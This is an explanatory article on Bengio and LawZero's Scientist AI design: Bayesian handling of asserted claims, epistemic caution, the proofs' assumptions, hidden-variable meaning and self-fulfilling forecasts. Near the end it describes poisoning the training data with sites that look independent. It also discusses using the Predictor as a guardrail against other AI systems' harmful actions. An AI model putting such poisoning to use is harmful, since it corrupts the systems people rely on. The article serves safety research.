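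Mistakes in this sorting could be serious, because the exact posterior gives every record probability 1. If a false claim is recorded as a factual observation, no later evidence can lower its probability. LawZero's descriptions also differ on which claims count as factual. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) counts claims in scientific papers as communication acts, while LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its examples of factual statements. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the conversion but do not give an algorithm. They expect rare errors, and suggest data-quality checks and more frequent abstention where errors would be dangerous.

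Each claim also gets a hidden variable for its truth. When a record shows that someone asserted X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, along with others such as that the person was mistaken, joking or lying. The network therefore has to give X a probability even in subjects where nobody has measured anything.

A user can then ask either whether X is true (the factual wording) or whether someone would say X (the communication wording). According to Bengio, the Predictor would answer the second question much as a language model does.

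### Two sources and one claim

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.3. A source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one assertion, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | one assertion) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

If a second source independently asserts the claim, the same factors apply again:

P(true | two assertions) = (0.3 × 0.8²) / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.192 / 0.255 ≈ 0.75

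But if the second source copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not the claim was true, so the repetition adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.53.

| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that a new independent source asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| One assertion | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| One assertion and a copy of it | 0.53 | 0.57 |
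| Two independent assertions | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The last two columns give the probabilities for the factual question and the communication question. As independent assertions accumulate, the first probability approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.8.

Usually nobody knows whether one source copied another. Suppose the two possibilities are initially equally probable. A copy always repeats the claim, whereas an independent source would assert it 57% of the time, so the repetition raises the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.64. Averaging the claim's probability over both causal models gives 0.64 × 0.53 + 0.36 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61.

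A network trained on raw text instead learns how often writers repeat a claim, as in the Great Wall example. If 99 websites copy the claim from the first website, the network's probability for it in similar passages moves towards 1, although the evidence is still a single assertion, which supports a probability of only 0.53.

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this point with an internet full of pages saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw pages would repeat the claim. In the contextualized dataset, they argue, each page only teaches the model more about the people who make the claim. This is right if the posterior treats the pages as copies or as parts of a campaign. Independent assertions should count as evidence, and ten of them would raise the probability of the claim in the example from 0.3 to 0.9999. A posterior that treated ten copies as independent reports would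 assign the same probability, though only 53% of such claims would be true.

### Training towards a posterior nobody can compute

PFNs can train on log loss because the simulator knows each hidden label. No record shows whether most human claims are true, so the Predictor needs a different objective, J. Bengio and colleagues require that

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q

They do not give a formula for J, but they describe training as the removal of inconsistencies. Bayes' rule suggests what one part of such an objective could look like. If X is the claim and A is its assertion, then consistent probabilities satisfy

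Q(X) Q(A | X) = Q(A) Q(X | A)

In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and Q(A) is 0.45. If the network gives the claim a probability of 0.9 after the assertion, the right side is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Training could penalise the difference between the two sides until this probability falls to 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53.

Consistency alone does not determine the answer, because a network that started from a prior of 0.6 could consistently arrive at 0.8. The objective therefore also has to tie the network to the chosen prior and the records. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Deleu and colleagues for learning a posterior over causal graphs as an early implementation, but a causal graph is far smaller than a model of everything people can state in words.

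The Scientist AI design also forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after someone releases a prediction, so that training does not reward the network for influencing events.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that bear on a question, such as "the second website copied the first". The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability. The system samples truth values z₁ to z_K from those probabilities and averages the resulting answers:

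Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(y | x, zₖ)

If the second website copied the first in six of ten samples, the average is 0.62, close to the exact 0.61. The Predictor can also answer without sampling, which is faster but may be less coherent.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor, which gives probabilities, has to be neutral. The Explainer, which proposes explanations, may produce misleading arguments because the Predictor evaluates them. But this evaluation does not catch omissions. If the Explainer never proposes copying, and the Predictor's direct answer treats the two websites as independent, the average stays at 0.75.

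Averaging did not reliably improve the answers of the language models Potash tested, but those models had not been trained on an objective like J.

### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident falsehoods, so they define a property that concerns only confident answers. Choose a level ρ between 0 and 1. A query is a failure if

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ

or if

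Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and Pₙ(y | x) > ρ

At level 0.1, a failure is a prediction above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or a prediction below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10.

| Prediction | Posterior | Failure at level 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No |
| 0.94 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | Yes |

A predictor in training is epistemically cautious if, at every level, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use falls to zero as training continues. Requiring this at every level closes the gap in the third row, because a prediction of 0.94 with a posterior of 0.50 is a failure at level 0.2. The fourth row is not a failure at any level. A predictor that always answers 0.5 would be epistemically cautious but useless, so the definition of an accurate Predictor also requires its answers to approach the posterior.

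Caution is also different from calibration. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.97 to each of 1,000 difficult mathematical statements, and 970 of them are true. The Predictor is perfectly calibrated on these statements, but if the axioms settle every one, the exact posterior gives the 30 false statements a probability of zero, so all 30 are failures at level 0.1. This can happen because the posterior assumes unlimited computation, while a calibrated predictor can be unsure because it has not worked out the answer.

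### What the proof assumes

The proof that the Predictor becomes cautious is short:

1. In a failure of the first kind, Q is above 1 − ρ/2 and Pₙ is below 1 − ρ, so they differ by more than ρ/2. The mirror case gives the same difference.
2. The share of failures is therefore at most the share of queries on which Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2.
3. Assume that, as training continues, there is a margin δ that shrinks to zero, and that the share of queries with an error above δ also shrinks to zero.
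4. Once δ is below ρ/2, the share of failures must shrink to zero as well.

For example, if the error is at most 0.05 on 99.9% of queries, then at most 0.1% of queries can be failures at level 0.1.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which assumes that training converges to the posterior on the queries that users will ask. The requirement on J does not guarantee this. An objective can have a single minimum that the optimiser never reaches, and training may rarely cover the kinds of question that matter in use. The PFNs that Hülskamp and colleagues tested had a far simpler prior and plentiful labelled data, but they still made noticeable errors on a small share of inputs.

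Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for most queries. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare ones. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions. The rare queries may be the important ones if the Predictor is used as a guardrail to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

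Most useful questions have no certain answer, so Bengio proposes asking about the posterior itself. "This action will cause harm" may be uncertain, but "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, a prediction between 0.92 and 0.93 establishes the statement about the posterior. However, the size of the error is hard to know without a way to compute Pₙ. Comparing several trained Predictors would miss any error they share, as with PFNs.

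### When the posterior is wrong

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the models it can consider and the data, and not on the effects of giving them. They stress that an honest answer can be mistaken. Suppose the prior in the two-source example assumes that sources assert false claims 30% of the time, but the real rate is 60%. The posterior after two independent assertions is still 0.75, but only 43% of claims asserted by both sources are true. A Predictor that matched this posterior exactly would have no failures of epistemic caution but would still be badly overconfident.

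Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that the Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power. More computing power can bring the Predictor closer to its posterior, but it does not correct a bad posterior. As with TabPFN, the remaining error comes from prior mismatch, or from too little data to correct the prior.

The argument for accuracy therefore needs the prior to include a correct causal model of the world. Bengio and colleagues support this premise by allowing programs of unlimited length, which can express every known scientific theory. That avoids the problem of a prior that allows only two kinds of coin. But a correct model's prior probability can be positive and still extremely small. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability, and the correct model is 1,000 bits longer than a wrong one that predicts almost as well. If each observation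 favours the correct model by 0.01 bits on average, the two become equally probable after 100,000 observations.

The second premise is that the data are informative. Formally, the information that Dₙ provides about the causal model must approach the information in everything observable:

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and O is the set of observable variables. This describes a limit and does not measure how close any actual dataset comes to it. Even complete observation would leave some questions unsettled, because Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable and say that people can at best infer their probability. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the result.

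Another requirement is that every future event must follow a causal mechanism that was already at work in some past event. This is plausible for the laws of physics. It is less helpful for a new kind of market or weapon, where the basic laws are the same but the data may contain little about their consequences.

The proof that posterior predictive distributions are calibrated averages over many cases drawn from the prior, but the Predictor would answer millions of questions about a single world, using the same posterior each time. If that posterior overestimates the reliability of a whole profession, thousands of answers will be overconfident together, and the proof does not rule this out.

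### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

In physics, measurements help fix what the factual wording means. In many other subjects, the only evidence about X is what people say, and assertions alone cannot show which value of the hidden variable means "true". Swapping the labels in the two-source example leaves the distribution of assertions unchanged, although "true" now has a prior probability of 0.7, and sources assert the claim 30% of the time if it is "true" and 80% of the time if it is "false".

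| | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one source asserts the claim | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability that two independent sources both do | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Probability that the claim is "true" after both do | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Any given pattern of assertions is equally probable under both versions, so more assertions can't distinguish them. A prior under which sources tend to favour the truth would distinguish them, and logical relations between statements might too. For example, "Marie lives in Paris" implies "Marie lives in France". If the network swapped true and false for both statements, this implication would become "everyone outside Paris lives outside France", which is false.

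Bengio and colleagues rely on constraints of this kind, which they call semantic anchoring. The same words name the hidden variable and the content of what people say. A hidden variable with the wrong meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and statements by many different authors. They expect the hidden variable to take on the intended meaning because that meaning explains all these records most compactly.

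They also expect causal models with factual variables to dominate the posterior, because a fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people say in many contexts. This works where the truth influences what people say. If sources assert a claim 60% of the time whether or not it is true, their assertions leave its probability at its prior value of 0.3. This is correct, since the assertions are useless as evidence, but the answer then depends entirely on the prior.

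Most consistency checks could miss a subtler error, in which the network treats "X is true" as "well-informed people accept X". This reading also gives consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, and well-informed people who accept that Marie lives in Paris also accept that she lives in France. The two readings differ only where well-informed people are wrong. The network would have to learn the difference from cases in which measurements contradict expert opinion, and then apply it to subjects with no measurements.

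Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred instead of what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves it. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the hidden variables might drift in meaning. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings match those of an ordinary language model. That test would detect a swap of true and false, but it might miss a drift towards accepted opinion, since such a model learns from what people write.

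Bengio and colleagues suggest several other tests, including asking factual questions of kinds that appeared in training mostly as communication acts. A developer could make this test stricter by withholding all of a field's measurements from training, keeping what people said about the field, and then comparing the Predictor's probabilities with the measurements.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

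Some forecasts affect the events they describe. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is at most 50%, but a higher forecast would make customers withdraw their money, raising the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be calibrated, but publishing the 90% forecast would cause many more failures.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. Their consistency condition for a published probability q is

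q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" means that someone sets the published value, so the value itself is not evidence about the past. Both 0.1 and 0.9 satisfy the condition. The choice between them falls to ordinary software around the Predictor, which must use explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no value satisfies the condition, the software can publish the one that comes closest. The same software can also withhold an answer that the Predictor expects to increase the risk of a specified harm.

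### Criticism and tests

One objection is that the dataset would contain few factual observations outside mathematics and the natural sciences, so the network might never learn to use the factual wording in other subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden truth variables provide training in every subject where people make claims. The network would then practise assigning probabilities to such statements, but this is useful only if the prior and the few available facts move those probabilities towards the truth.

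Another objection concerns contested claims, such as moral ones, which may be neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues reply that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false, whatever one thinks of the moral claim, so the data can be accurate without settling the philosophical question. They accept that the Predictor has no guarantee of converging on moral truth, and limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite answer.

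At Bengio's talk, a questioner worried that an attacker who knew about the conversion step could exploit it to poison the training data. Bengio answered that text from untrusted websites would enter the data only as communication acts, and that developers must secure the collection process. This prevents a planted sentence from being recorded as fact, but an attacker could still create ten websites that look independent. If the posterior missed the connection between them, they would be enough to raise the probability of the claim in the example to 0.9999. Bengio and colleagues say their design does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution or the conversion step.

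Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. He was also sceptical that a Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, since the leading companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. He answered the concern about timing by arguing that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. This argument supports funding the research but does not show that the Predictor's probabilities would be calibrated.

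The strongest evidence would come from testing a trained Predictor, but no published test was known as of late November 2026. The 2026 theory paper contains no experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could retain a language model's abilities, because one can recover next-word probabilities from the probabilities of communication acts. They say they have not verified this empirically, and they list tests of contextualization and epistemic caution as future work.

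In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that they planned to evaluate each component at increasing scales. In November, LawZero's *Research* listed an experiment on whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but none on a trained Predictor. This is only weak evidence that no such experiment had been done, because the list also left out the 2026 theory paper. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published the same month, said researchers were still building the system.

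The design starts from random weights instead of a pretrained language model. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, a version that could compete with the leading models would cost billions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a smaller test, fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with their objective, could provide early evidence about its reasoning and safety. LawZero has had more money for such work since September 2026, when the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, partly for computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.
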